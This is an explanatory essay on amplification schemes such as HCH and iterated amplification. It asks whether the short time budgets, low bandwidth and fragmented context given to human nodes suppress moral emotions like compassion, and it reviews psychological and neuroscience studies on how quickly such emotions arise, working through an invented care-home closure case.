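# Do short time limits or missing context remove moral emotion from amplification schemes?

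## Amplification schemes and the people who answer their subquestions

An amplification scheme answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions, giving these to copies of a person or a model, and combining the answers. AI safety researchers proposed the first such schemes between 2016 and 2018. They wanted to train AI systems on tasks too large for any one person to perform or judge, such as setting economic policy or securing a big computer network, and to have those systems keep to human values.

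People who answer subquestions in an amplification scheme each get a small piece of the problem and limited time, and most never learn what the whole problem was. Someone who read the whole of a sad or unjust case might feel compassion, anger or guilt, while someone who had one fragment of it for fifteen minutes might feel nothing and might answer differently as a result. If so, the cause could be the short time, the fragment's abstract wording, the facts missing from it, or some other circumstance that accompanies these. A designer would need to know which, because each cause would need a different fix.

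### HCH

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the idealised scheme in January 2016 and gave it the recursive name HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Suppose a man called Hugh is given a question and can ask a machine whatever he likes before writing his answer. The machine replies exactly as Hugh would if he were given the same question and could consult the same machine. In effect, Hugh is consulting copies of himself, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on without end.

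In symbols, let H(Q, M) be the answer that a person H writes to question Q with the help of a machine M. HCH is then a machine that satisfies

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

for every question Q. One can also build it up in layers. Layer 0 is the person alone, layer 1 is the person with helpers from layer 0, layer 2 is the person with helpers from layer 1, and HCH is the limit if the layers never stop. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, pictures the result as a massive tree of humans who consult one another. Each place in the tree is a node: one person, or one model imitating a person, who answers one subquestion. Questions pass down the tree and answers pass up, and a node knows nothing of the case beyond what these contain.

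Christiano offered HCH as the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgement, though he admitted that it had plenty of problems. The argument for its safety is that if every node is a sensible and well-meaning person, the tree contains only the kind of reasoning such people do, so the final answer should reflect their values. Hubinger accordingly expects the safety of HCH to depend heavily on which humans fill the tree and what policy they follow there. Feelings matter here because a person who is kind in ordinary life may still judge coldly at a node, in which case choosing kind people does less to make HCH safe than it seemed to.

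### Training a model to imitate the tree

Nobody can run an endless tree of people. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification as a way to approach it with machine learning. A human expert H works with several copies of a model X, and X learns to reproduce what they produce together. Four processes run at the same time:

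1. The expert takes a question, writes a subquestion that would help, and reads X's answer to it. After a fixed number of such rounds the expert writes a final answer, and the program stores the whole record.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict the expert's choices, that is, the subquestions and the final answers.
3. H′ takes the expert's place and, with X's help, answers many more questions.
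4. X trains on these questions and final answers until it can give the answers directly, without any subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so the expert can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those simple answers. The expert can then break slightly harder questions into simple ones, X learns the slightly harder answers, and the cycle continues. If all goes well, the final X approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the expert. Training does not preserve the tree of subquestions, so X may reach its answers in a quite different way, including by considering a problem as a whole.

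The model learns from records that contain only the text of the expert's subquestions and answers, so anything the expert felt while writing them can affect the model only to the extent that it changed the wording.

Christiano and colleagues tested the proposal on five toy tasks from computer science. In one, X had to say where an item ends up after a fixed reshuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. The question can be split by finding the item's position after half the repetitions, then applying the same number again. X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly slower than a model trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program took the place of the human expert, and the three researchers say their results don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a less technical account of the same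 work, describes the idea as very early-stage and leaves the use of real people for later because of the complications they bring. No person served as a node in these experiments, so they provide no evidence about what a person in that role would feel.

### Many short efforts in place of one long one

The hope behind amplification was that a tree of people who each think briefly could do the work of one person who thinks for a very long time. This rests on two assumptions, which OpenAI illustrates with the job of defending a computer network. The first is that a person who cannot defend the whole network can still divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The second is that a person can do the smallest parts unaided, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

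Choosing where to live is a more everyday example. A buyer with unlimited time could visit every neighbourhood of a hundred cities and check the safety, prices and walks in each. The buyer could instead divide this search among many copies of themselves. A separate copy would check each feature of a neighbourhood, another would form an overall view of that neighbourhood, and further copies would compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one remained. Each copy would work only briefly, but the buyer would still get something like the result of a long search.

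Ought, a non-profit, studied whether thinking can proceed in small, mostly independent tasks. A thought experiment on its project page, *Factored Cognition*, shows how quickly the minutes add up. You have 15 minutes and a computer, and you may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Together, your helpers do 25 hours of thinking. If each of them also has 100 helpers, the second layer adds 2,500 hours. A third layer adds 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work, though nobody works for more than 15 minutes.

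The time limit on each person seems to exist mostly because it makes training data easier to collect. Training a model takes a great many examples, and a billion records of people thinking for ten minutes are far easier to collect than a billion records of people thinking for a thousand days. The limit did not come from a theory of how people judge well or how long they need to be moved by something.

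Critics found the comparison with a long thinker too generous. They saw the tree as closer to an endless bureaucracy, in which underlings think briefly and pass the matter to underlings of their own. Defenders largely conceded this, but said that the long thinker was an aid to intuition and that the tree need only match an expert in ability. Whether it can is also unsettled. Hubinger thinks this depends on the tasks. The tree would fall short if they call for sudden flashes of insight that trees of people cannot reproduce, and should do well if a person can always break a task that is too hard into easier ones. In a relay experiment in autumn 2018, programmers each worked for ten minutes before handing the code to a newcomer. They solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. This debate was about ability, and a tree could match a long thinker's ability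 to forecast costs yet lack the pity that the long thinker would have come to feel in the second week.

By 2026, large teams of AI agents were dividing work in a similar way. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a run at the AI company Anthropic in which one lead agent and 999 helpers produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Unlike the nodes of HCH, these agents shared notes in a database. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), such agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, a description that could also apply to a node.

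### Time budget and bandwidth

The time budget is the total time a node has for its subquestion. Readers of Christiano's proposals usually take it to be between 15 minutes and a day, though his earliest sketch allowed a few days. Time pressure means a deadline short enough to make a person hurry, so someone with 15 minutes for a two-minute question has a time budget but is not under time pressure.

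Bandwidth is how much information a node may take in, which is separate from how long it may think. A high-bandwidth node receives a request in ordinary language, reads as much of the attached material as time allows, and can look at whatever its helpers send back. A low-bandwidth node can receive only inputs from a fixed, finite set, including the answers from its helpers. It may forward longer material to other nodes but may not read it. This restriction is for security, because a very short message leaves little room for an argument that could corrupt its reader.

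Christiano guessed that a set of 10^8 possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10^30 probably unsafe, and he was unsure about the range between. Sets of these sizes can cover only short passages. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^8 possible two-word phrases and 10^28 possible seven-word phrases. Ordinary English is far more predictable than words drawn at random, so a set limited to plausible text can cover longer passages, about 10 words for 10^8 inputs and about 38 words for 10^30.

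The time limit and the input size are independent, so a node could have a full day to consider a ten-word input. Low bandwidth also makes it possible to replace the person at a node with a table. If the possible inputs form a finite set, somebody could record the person's response to each one in advance and use those records instead. Accounts of HCH differ over how much of a freely thinking human remains at each node.

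Both settings apply to questions about long documents. Christiano and colleagues consider a file too large for one person, such as a hundred-page design document, and propose that the expert look only at small parts of it as needed. The expert would divide the question into pieces that depend on less and less of the file, until each piece depends on a few isolated facts.

### The care-home case

In an invented example, a county must decide whether to close a home for 40 disabled adults. Closing it would save 1.2 million a year. The case file is 60 pages long, about 24,000 words, and one page is a letter from a resident named Ruth. She is 61 and has lived in the home for 23 years. Every morning she has breakfast with her friend Joan, who cannot speak, and Ruth is the one who knows what Joan's gestures mean. In the letter she asks, "Who will sit with Joan when I am not there?"

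At 240 words a minute, one person needs 100 minutes to read the file. A node with a day can read all of it and have most of the day left to think. A node with 15 minutes can read 3,600 words, or nine pages, if it does nothing but read. If it picks those pages at random, there is a 15 per cent chance that Ruth's letter is among them.

So the scheme divides the question. Christiano and colleagues give a sample tree for comparing two designs of a transit system, with branches for usefulness, cost and risks, and a tree for the care home can follow the same pattern:

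```
Should the county close the home?
|
+-- A. How much would closure save?
|
+-- B. Are there places elsewhere for the 40 residents?
|
+-- C. How would the move affect the residents?
|     |
|     +-- C1. What do the care assessments predict?
|     +-- C2. What do the residents want?
|
+-- D. What does the law require of the county?
```

| Node | What it reads | What it passes up |
|---|---|---|
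| A | Three pages of accounts | About 1.2 million a year. |
| B | Two pages listing vacancies in other homes | Yes: 43 vacancies, most within 30 miles. |
| C1 | Eight pages of care assessments | Distress for some months, then recovery in most cases. |
| C2 | Six pages of letters, Ruth's among them | Most who wrote want to stay. They mention friends and familiar staff. |
| C | The answers from C1 and C2 | Most residents object. Expect distress for some months, then recovery in most cases. |
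| D | Two pages of legal advice | The county must consult the residents and offer each a suitable place. |
| Top node | The four subquestions and the answers from A, B, C and D | The decision |

C2's answer reduces Ruth's question about Joan to "friends", and C's answer omits it. Each answer is a fair reply to its subquestion, so nobody in the tree has been careless.

The top node bases its decision on about 70 words, which take some twenty seconds to read. Even a 15-minute budget gives it ample time, but nothing in those words would move anyone much. If the top node feels nothing, lack of time is therefore an unlikely explanation. C2 does have Ruth's own words, but the six pages take ten minutes to read, which leaves five to weigh the letters and write an answer. C2 may well hurry, so lack of time would be a fairly good explanation if C2 felt nothing.

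With high bandwidth, the top node could request the letter if it knew the letter existed. With low bandwidth, neither it nor C2 could read the letter even then. Nodes further down would have to split up the page and process it a few words at a time. The one sentence about Joan is ten words long, which would use up the whole allowance of a node at the safe end of Christiano's range.

A moral emotion is a feeling tied to the welfare of others or to right and wrong, such as compassion, anger at injustice, guilt or admiration. County councillors who read the whole file would probably feel some of these, and the feeling might affect how they weighed 1.2 million a year against 40 people's homes. Christiano and colleagues expect the person who combines the answers to make this kind of value judgement, for instance about how to compare benefits and which risks to accept. The worry about lost moral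 emotion arises because that person, the top node in the care-home tree, has never heard of Ruth.

Several features of the design could be responsible, and they tend to arrive together. A short budget limits how much a node can read, so another node has to shorten the material, and short summaries tend to be general ones. The suspects are these:

- Too small a time budget: the feeling needs more minutes than the node has.
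- Time pressure: the node has minutes enough, but the deadline makes it hurry.
- Abstraction: the node reads "distress for some months" where the file has Ruth and Joan at breakfast.
- Missing context: the letter never reaches the node, or the node does not know that its question about vacancies concerns the closure of somebody's home.
- Distance: the people affected are strangers whom the node will never meet.
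- Divided responsibility: every node supplies one small part, and none of them feels that it closed the home.

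## What it means for a moral emotion to be lost

An emotion counts as lost only by comparison. Suppose a councillor reads all 60 pages of the care-home file while a similar person, as the top node, reads 70 words. The loss is the difference between what the two feel. To measure it, a researcher needs a definition that distinguishes moral emotion from moral judgement, since both readers might conclude that closure is wrong even if they feel differently about it.

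### The moral emotions

In *The Moral Emotions*, Haidt (2003) identifies moral emotions by two features. First, they arise easily even when the person has no stake in the event. Fear mostly follows from threats to oneself, whereas reading about an injustice can make people angry on a stranger's behalf. Second, they incline people to benefit others or uphold the social order, for instance by comforting a victim or making amends. Emotions have these features to different degrees, so Haidt draws no sharp line between moral emotions and the rest.

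He sorts the main ones into four families, and the care-home file could prompt something from each:

- Contempt, anger and disgust are responses to what others do wrong. A councillor might be angry if the county had once promised the residents a home for life.
- Shame, embarrassment and guilt concern one's own conduct. A councillor who voted for closure might feel guilty about Ruth.
- Compassion is a response to suffering, such as Ruth's and Joan's.
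- Gratitude and elevation are responses to what others do well. Elevation is the warm feeling of seeing someone act admirably, as Ruth does when she interprets Joan's gestures.

These can disappear separately. A node might feel compassion for Ruth but no guilt, because it doesn't regard the closure as its own doing. An experiment that measured only compassion would miss the lost guilt.

Psychologists have studied compassion far more than elevation or gratitude. *Compassion* (Goetz, Keltner and Simon-Thomas, 2010) defines it as the feeling that arises when we witness another's suffering and makes us want to help. Empathy means sharing the other person's emotion. A reader would feel empathy by sharing Ruth's dread and compassion by wanting to spare her from it. Witnessing suffering can also cause personal distress, a discomfort that makes people want to get away from the sufferer.

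Researchers still disagree about whether compassion is a brief state, a lasting trait or a cultivated way of relating to suffering, and the definition they choose affects what a study measures (Yang and Ma, 2026, *Dimension-Specific Attentional Sensitivity in Fears of Compassion*). The brief state matters most for amplification, because a compassionate person working as a node keeps the trait but may never enter the state.

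### How appraisal sets off an emotion

Bonard (2024), in *Emotions Represent Evaluative Properties Unconsciously*, uses the example of a mouse running across a kitchen to explain why psychologists believe that a step called appraisal comes between an event and an emotion. Appraisal is the process of evaluating how an event bears on one's goals, needs and values. One person appraises the mouse as a threat and feels fear, while another appraises it as a nuisance and feels anger. People evaluate, mostly without being aware of it, how much the event matters, what will follow from it, whether it was expected, who caused it, and how well they can cope. A typical emotion also includes an urge to act, bodily changes, an outward expression and a conscious feeling.

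For many moral emotions, the central appraisal is that an event harms someone and that someone caused it. Goetz and colleagues propose a fuller list for compassion, in which the observer must perceive suffering, see the sufferer as relevant to the observer's own life or values, not blame the sufferer for the suffering, and feel able to cope with the situation. The evidence on blame is strong. They cite a meta-analysis of 39 studies of helping and 25 of aggression, in which people felt less sympathy and more anger toward those who had more control over the source of their suffering (correlations of −0.45 and 0.52). The evidence on coping was indirect, since no study up to 2010 had tested how feeling able to cope affects the compassion a person feels.

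A councillor with Ruth's letter has the information this appraisal requires. Ruth will lose Joan through no fault of her own, and the council can prevent it. Node B has only two pages of vacancies in other homes, which mention no victim or harm. Unless somebody tells B that the vacancies are for people who must leave their home, B has nothing to appraise as a wrong.

### Judging without feeling

A person can also recognise a harm, judge it correctly and remain unmoved. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, distinguishes four kinds of judgement, which differ in what the person has to consider:

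| Kind of judgement | Example from the care-home case | What the person considers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | It is bad that Ruth will lose Joan. | The behaviour or the outcome |
| Norm judgement | The county must not close the home without consulting the residents. | The action, usually before anyone takes it |
| Wrongness judgement | The county was wrong to close the home. | The action and the reasons behind it |
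| Blame judgement | The county deserves blame for the residents' distress. | The outcome, who caused it, whether they meant to, why, and whether they could have prevented it |

Some evidence suggests that these are different. In one experiment that Malle describes, people considered whether to switch a runaway train onto another track, where it would kill one person instead of several. One group judged whether switching was permissible, and 65 per cent said it was. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35 per cent of a second group should have called switching wrong, but 49 per cent did. Other studies found almost identical ratings for "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy", so the boundaries remain uncertain.

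None of the four obviously requires an emotion. Even evaluation, which psychologists usually regard as a matter of feeling, may not require one, since Malle points out that people seem to judge an event bad faster than they can report any feeling about it. The top node could read that most residents object, reason that a county should not override people about their own home without a pressing need, and judge closure wrong without feeling anything. The councillor might reach the same verdict in tears, so a matching verdict does not show that the emotion survived.

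Psychologists disagree about how much emotions alter moral judgements. On one view, emotions amplify these judgements, so a wrong seems worse to someone who is angry about it. If so, losing an emotion might change the price a node would accept. Both readers might refuse to close the home for 1.2 million a year, but the unmoved one might agree at 1.5 million and the moved one only at 3 million.

### Absent, weak and unreported emotion

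The emotion may never arise. This is probably true of the top node and node B, because neither has read about Ruth.

The emotion may also arise only weakly. C2 reads Ruth's letter but has little time to think about it, so it might feel just a brief pang. The councillor, with the rest of the day to think about Joan's breakfasts, would feel something strong enough to affect the decision.

Or C2 may feel as much as the councillor but not report it. Someone unmoved could have written the same answer about friends and familiar staff. An emotion is unreported in this sense only if it has no effect on the answer. If C2 would have left out the friends had it felt nothing, then its feeling did reach node C through the answer, though C could not know this.

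One of these losses can cause another. When C2 leaves its compassion out of the answer, C has little to be moved by, and the top node has even less. The losses also need different remedies. If C2 is moved but doesn't say so, giving it more time may not help, but asking it what seemed most troubling in the letters might be enough.

Averages can hide the difference between absent and weak emotion. Suppose ten people read the whole file and each rate their compassion at 6 out of 10, while ten people acting as nodes average 3. All ten nodes may feel 3, or five may feel 6 and the other five nothing. The first pattern would suggest that something weakens the emotion in everyone, while the second would suggest that half of them never made the appraisal, perhaps because they never reached Ruth's letter. An experimenter therefore needs to look at each person's rating as well as the mean.

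### How to measure what a node feels

The simplest way to measure a moral emotion is to ask people to rate what they feel. In six studies that Goetz and colleagues describe, people who rated themselves as compassionate also tended to rate themselves as sympathetic, moved, tender, warm and soft-hearted. Words such as alarmed, upset and distressed formed a separate group. A questionnaire with words from both groups can therefore help to tell compassion from personal distress, but only partly, because ratings on the two were correlated at between 0.44 and 0.75.

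*A Comparison of Self-Reports and Unobtrusive Multimodal Measures of Stress* lists other weaknesses of self-report: careless answers, answers that make the person look good, and interruption of the task. A person who has just read about Ruth and Joan may well guess that a decent reader ought to feel something, and say so. Interruption is a particular problem when the experiment is testing time limits. Twelve ratings at five seconds each take a minute, a fifth of the time C2 has left after reading. The experimenter can ask for the ratings after the answer is finished, but a brief feeling may have faded by then.

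Bodily signs are harder to fake. In one experiment, young children's hearts slowed during films about a girl whose pet bird had died and a girl who struggled to walk, and sped up during a film about a frightening thunderstorm. Films that cause distress also raise skin conductance, a measure of slight sweating, more than films that cause compassion. But the heart also slows during sustained attention to the outside world, so a node that was only reading closely might look compassionate.

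According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, heart rate mainly reflects whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, and skin conductance reflects how aroused the person is. It adds that a meta-analysis could not confirm that each emotion has its own bodily pattern. *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging* (Laulan, Millet and Rimmele, 2026) summarises laboratory studies of young adults that found small to moderate correlations between self-reports and bodily signs. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* concludes that self-report should come first, since the same emotion can accompany very different bodily responses. That seems right for the care-home case. A heart monitor could not be used if the node is a model, and with a human reader it could suggest a reaction to the letter, but not whether the reaction was compassion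 for Ruth or anger at the county.

Compassion is also hard to identify from a face. When American participants saw photographs of people posing compassion, 30 per cent chose the label "compassion" and 37 per cent chose "sadness".

Giving up money or time is some evidence that a feeling has force. Children who reported more compassion while watching a video about others who had lost their parents also gave away more of the money they had earned in the experiment. In other studies, where participants heard an appeal for help but could easily leave, those who reported more compassion helped more and those who reported more distress helped less. An experimenter could let C2 donate part of its fee to the residents, or stay on unpaid to reread the letters. C2 might refuse and still feel something because, as Haidt observes, people often don't act as an emotion inclines them to. It might also donate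 out of a sense of duty. And anger inclines people towards retaliation or redress, so an angry node might keep its money but sign a complaint.

Of these measures, only the content of the answer shows what the rest of the tree receives. An experimenter could check whether an answer mentions Joan, how serious it makes the separation sound, and what it recommends. This check necessarily misses emotion that the node leaves out of the answer, and an answer format with room only for a number would hide nearly all feeling. The experimenter could also see emotion where there was none, since a person can write "cruel" as a considered evaluation and feel nothing. To detect emotion left out of the answer, the experimenter must combine measures and look for a group of nodes who report strong compassion, or give up money, yet write answers that readers cannot tell from those of unmoved nodes.

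### Whether gut feeling is a safety check

A scheme that lost moral emotion might still decide well, or even better. In 2018, two writers on AI safety, Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev, disagreed about which part of human thinking keeps people from terrible mistakes. Dai warned designers not to assume that humans are safe, and listed moral and philosophical reflection among the built-in mechanisms that protect people. Slepnev thought that reflection can lead almost anywhere and that low-level instincts keep it in check. He imagined someone whose grand theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, but whose gut feeling is that killing so many people is wrong.

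Dai replied that gut instincts were trained on a very narrow range of cases and are unreliable outside it. In his example, you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and find that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May you shut it down? Does it help to save the game first, and does it still help if you never mean to resume it? What if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game elsewhere in the galaxy? Dai added that leaving the game running is not a safe choice either, because if shutting it down is permissible, you may be wasting resources that could do more good. He agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but saw no remedy except to get better at it.

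Another participant offered a rule based on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that the worst thing about deleting a mind is the loss of something unique. On this rule, identical copies are expendable. Dai objected with a case in which one creature can read the knowledge and experiences of a second creature that is suffering terribly with no end in sight. Under the rule, the first creature should preserve the second for its knowledge, and the suffering would carry no weight. Dai found this intuitively wrong, so he was using an intuition to test a theory, in a case about as remote from ordinary life as the computer game. This fits his later suggestion that fast intuition and slow reasoning should act as safety checks for each other.

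Dai's objection has little force in the care-home case. People have long experience of losing homes and friends, so a councillor's instinctive reaction to Ruth's letter has relevant experience behind it. The objection has more force for some of the tasks amplification was meant for, such as economic policy, where a small change can affect millions of people in ways nobody has experienced. But Slepnev's worry also grows with the size of the task, because a tree that does the equivalent of 125 years of reasoning has many more chances to reach a monstrous conclusion. Intuition and reasoning can check each other only if at least some nodes can react to what acting on the reasoning would do to people.

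### Whether compassion is too partial to be worth keeping

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight. It picks out one person, usually someone near or similar to us, and leaves everyone else in the dark, however many they are. Bloom argues that people should rely instead on a cooler concern for others, together with reasoning about what helps them.

Compassion has some of the same bias. In a study that Goetz and colleagues describe, participants imagined that a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a close relative had been evicted. How close they felt to the person accounted for the whole link between their compassion and their willingness to help. Stereotypes also matter. People tend to pity groups they see as warm but not competent, such as disabled people, and to feel contempt for groups they see as neither, such as homeless people. Councillors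 who are moved by a file about Ruth's home might therefore feel nothing on reading an otherwise similar one about a hostel for homeless men.

The bias could also affect the care-home decision. Suppose the county would otherwise spend the 1.2 million on home help for 150 other disabled people, at 8,000 each, none of whom has written a letter. A councillor who has just read Ruth's letter may give her far more weight than any of them. On Bloom's argument, a node given no information about her might decide more fairly.

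One reply is that compassion can widen. In *Toward Generalized Concern*, Peplak and Malti (2021) use "global compassion" to mean concern for anyone who suffers, including strangers and enemies. They interviewed 168 children and adolescents about imagined situations in which a peer who had previously hurt them was harmed. On average, participants reported moderate compassion even for this peer, though 15-year-olds reported less than 11-year-olds. People can evidently feel compassion for those outside their own circle, but we shouldn't assume that this compassion increases with age.

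Bloom's argument supports an unfeeling tree less than it first seems to, because he objects to empathy as a guide but wants to keep concern for others, and a node that feels nothing may have neither. A lack of feeling also doesn't make a node impartial. The top node works from whatever its helpers pass up, and neither its 70 words nor the councillor's 60 pages mention the 150 people who need home help. A page about one of them would give both the node and the councillor a reason to consider the group, and the councillor could still read Ruth's letter.

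## How quickly moral emotions arise

A simple argument suggests that a small time budget does little harm by itself:

1. Moral emotions arise within seconds of understanding a case.
2. Nodes have between 15 minutes and a day.
3. A short budget does nothing else that would block these emotions.

Therefore a short budget alone does not remove moral emotions.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. Premise 2 just states the time limits people usually have in mind for these schemes. Premise 3 is the weak one, because a short limit may also make a node hurry and may force the designer to ask narrower questions. Either could suppress an emotion that needs only seconds. These effects matter only if premise 1 holds, because if compassion took an hour to appear, a 15-minute node would feel none, even if it were relaxed and well informed.

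Premise 1 is about when an emotion begins, not when it peaks or how long it lasts. An emotion could begin in a second and keep growing for hours. The time to onset is measured from when the person understands the case. C2 needs about 100 seconds to read Ruth's one-page letter. If compassion took another ten seconds to begin, C2 would still feel it within two minutes of picking up the letter.

### Brain responses in the first half-second

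The shortest times come from brain recordings. For *The speed of morality* (2012), the neuroscientists Jean Decety and Stephanie Cacioppo recorded electrical activity at the scalp while adults watched clips of people being harmed, either accidentally or deliberately. Deliberate harm produced a response after 62 milliseconds in an area at the side of the brain that helps people work out what others intend. Responses followed after 122 milliseconds in the amygdala, a deep structure that reacts to things that matter to us, and after 182 milliseconds in a region behind the forehead that helps weigh up outcomes.

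Scalp recordings are poor at locating activity in deep brain structures. For *Early detection of intentional harm in the human amygdala*, Hesse, Mikulan and colleagues therefore recorded from electrodes inside the brains of three patients with severe epilepsy. The patients watched short sequences of three pictures and said whether the harm was deliberate. The amygdala responded more to deliberate than to accidental harm between 80 and 200 milliseconds after the first picture appeared. The researchers could use its activity over the first second to sort the two kinds of harm correctly about 71 per cent of the time.

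A larger experiment found a slower sequence. In *Temporal dynamics of implicit moral evaluation*, Cenka, Spaccasassi and colleagues (2024) tested 66 adults because they thought earlier samples were too small and earlier results inconsistent. Responses to harmful and harmless scenes differed after about 170 milliseconds, but responses to deliberate and accidental harm differed only after about 400. *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation* (2026) describes the brain processes behind our harsher view of deliberate harm as still under debate.

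Whichever figure is right, these signals are not felt emotions. In UChicago News' *Moral evaluations of harm are instant and emotional, brain study shows*, Decety calls working out intent the first step in a moral computation. A person can make that appraisal and remain unmoved. Hesse and colleagues also take the amygdala's response as a sign that the brain has registered intent and importance. Cenka and colleagues did not ask participants what they felt. During the clips, participants only decided whether each scene was indoors or outdoors, and afterwards they rated the victim's pain, the attacker's malice and whether the act was permissible.

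It is also a little odd that the early differences in both experiments appeared during the first picture, which stayed on the screen for half a second. In Cenka and colleagues' clips, this picture only introduced the two people and the setting. Each clip ran eight times, so participants may have recognised the scene and remembered what came next. The recordings are good evidence that the brain can start to sort harms almost at once, but they provide little evidence about when anyone begins to feel angry or sorry.

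### Reports of feeling after one sentence

To learn when people feel something, a researcher has to ask them. Cusimano, Magar and Malle (2017), in *Judgment Before Emotion*, did this in four online experiments with 782 people in total. Participants read one-sentence stories, such as one in which Lisa passes a homeless man asking for money and spits on the ground in front of him. Each sentence stayed on screen for 4.5 seconds. Then a single word and a scale from 1 to 7 replaced it, and participants pressed a number as fast as they could.

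Participants had learned beforehand what each word stood for. "BAD?" meant "How bad was the thing that happened?", "BLAME?" was about how much blame the main character deserved, and "FEEL?", "ANGRY?" or "UPSET?" was about the participant's own state. Nobody knew which word would come next. The average times for deliberate acts were these:

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling | Time to report the feeling | Time to judge "bad" |
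|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 241 | Any feeling | 2.56 s | 2.33 s |
| 2 | 237 | Anger | 2.31 s | 2.13 s |
| 3 | 111 | Anger | 1.75 s | 1.60 s |
| 4 | 193 | Upset | 1.82 s | 1.56 s |

In experiments 3 and 4, the question disappeared after five seconds, which may be why people answered faster. For accidents and events that nobody caused, people took between 1.66 and 2.64 seconds to report a feeling. They usually judged an event bad slightly faster than they reported a feeling about it, though for accidents the difference was often too small to be reliable. They never reported a feeling reliably faster than they assigned blame.

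Cusimano and colleagues wanted to test theories that people consult their feelings to decide what is wrong. If those theories were right, the feeling should have come first. The researchers acknowledge other explanations for the delay. Participants had to turn their attention from the story to themselves, and three-quarters of the questions were about the story, so a question about feelings may have surprised them. The feeling might also have begun while they were reading, before the timing started.

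The order hardly matters for a node, because the largest gap in the table is about a quarter of a second and no node has to answer that quickly. The total time is more useful. Even in the slowest condition, participants took only about seven seconds on average from first seeing the sentence to pressing a key, and 4.5 of those seconds were for reading.

But a participant who felt nothing could press 1, and the researchers timed that answer like any other. They analysed the times but not the ratings. In experiments 3 and 4, half the questions about anger or upset followed stories about good events, when most people presumably felt neither. So the experiments show how quickly people can report how much they feel, including when they feel nothing, but not that one sentence was enough to make anyone angry.

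These results still make a slow onset less likely. If anger at Lisa for spitting at a homeless man typically took minutes to arise, nearly all the participants' reports would have been of feeling nothing, and it seems hard to believe that people stayed so calm after reading about her. Cusimano and colleagues caution that their results may hold only for fairly common or extreme acts. Closing a care home is neither, and a reader may need longer to decide whether it wrongs anybody.

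### Compassion for social pain and admiration for virtue

The most serious evidence against premise 1 concerns the emotions Ruth's letter would be most likely to stir. In *Neural correlates of admiration and compassion*, Immordino-Yang, McColl and colleagues (2009) used true stories about physical pain (such as a sports injury), social pain (such as grief or rejection), remarkable skill, and remarkable virtue. They scanned volunteers' brains to measure blood flow in the anterior insula, a region that tracks the state of the body and becomes active during emotion.

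The response to physical pain rose and faded quickly. The responses to social pain and to both kinds of admiration built up more slowly and lasted longer. Marziali reports in *Nobler Instincts Take Time*, a news article from the researchers' university, that the 13 volunteers needed six to eight seconds to respond fully to stories of virtue or social pain. Immordino-Yang told Marziali that moral decisions about other people's social and psychological situations need enough time and reflection. If things happen too fast, she said, people may never fully experience emotions about what others are going through.

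Eight seconds is less than one per cent of a 15-minute limit, so even at face value the result is consistent with premise 1, although it sounds very similar to the worry about nodes. The finding could be a concern for someone who scrolls past a headline every three seconds, but it gives no reason to think that compassion for Ruth takes longer than 15 minutes.

The estimate of six to eight seconds is uncertain. In *Neural Correlates of Admiration and Compassion and Envy and Schadenfreude*, the pseudonymous blogger Neurocritic (2009) noted that blood flow lags behind the firing of nerve cells. After a simple flash of light, it takes about five seconds to peak, and the published curves do not correct for this. If the six to eight seconds come from those curves, the nerve cells may have needed only one to three. A reader of the blog replied that the lag within one brain region should be the same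 for every kind of story, so it cannot explain why social pain produced a slower response than physical pain. That seems right, and the difference may well be real. However, it rests on only 13 people, and Immordino-Yang and colleagues wrote "if replicated" when discussing its possible implications.

The preparation before the scan matters more. Each volunteer first spent two hours with an experimenter, who presented all 50 stories in full, at 60 to 90 seconds each, and asked after each one how it made the volunteer feel. In the scanner, the volunteers saw only a five-second reminder of each story. They had to bring back the earlier feeling as strongly as they could and press a button to rate what they now felt. The researchers analysed only the trials in which the volunteers had managed to bring the feeling back.

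The volunteers therefore had the whole context before the timing began. They took six to eight seconds to revive a feeling about somebody whose story they knew. This may be quicker than feeling compassion for a stranger, because they already understood the situation, or slower, because they first had to remember it. Since the analysis left out the failures, we cannot tell from the study how often a five-second reminder produced no feeling at all.

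Immordino-Yang, Yang and Damasio (2014) later used the same procedure with 47 people in *Correlations between social-emotional feelings and anterior insula activity*, and explained why the full stories came first. There was no time to show enough of them in the scanner, and they thought shorter versions were unlikely to produce any social emotion beyond empathy. In their example, someone who sees a man dining alone may feel compassion if they know that his wife has recently died, but would otherwise see only a man having dinner. The researchers did not compare long and short stories, so their claim about shorter versions was an assumption. If they were right, a viewer who has only a five-second clip is limited more by missing information than by lack of time.

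The later study also suggests caution in using insula activity to time feelings. That activity varied with both the heart's response and the reported strength of feeling, but each accounted for a different part of the variation. A slow insula response might therefore partly reflect the body's reaction, and the feeling could have come sooner. Heart rate peaked about ten seconds after the reminder began, but each trial lasted only about 18 seconds, so the study would have missed a later peak.

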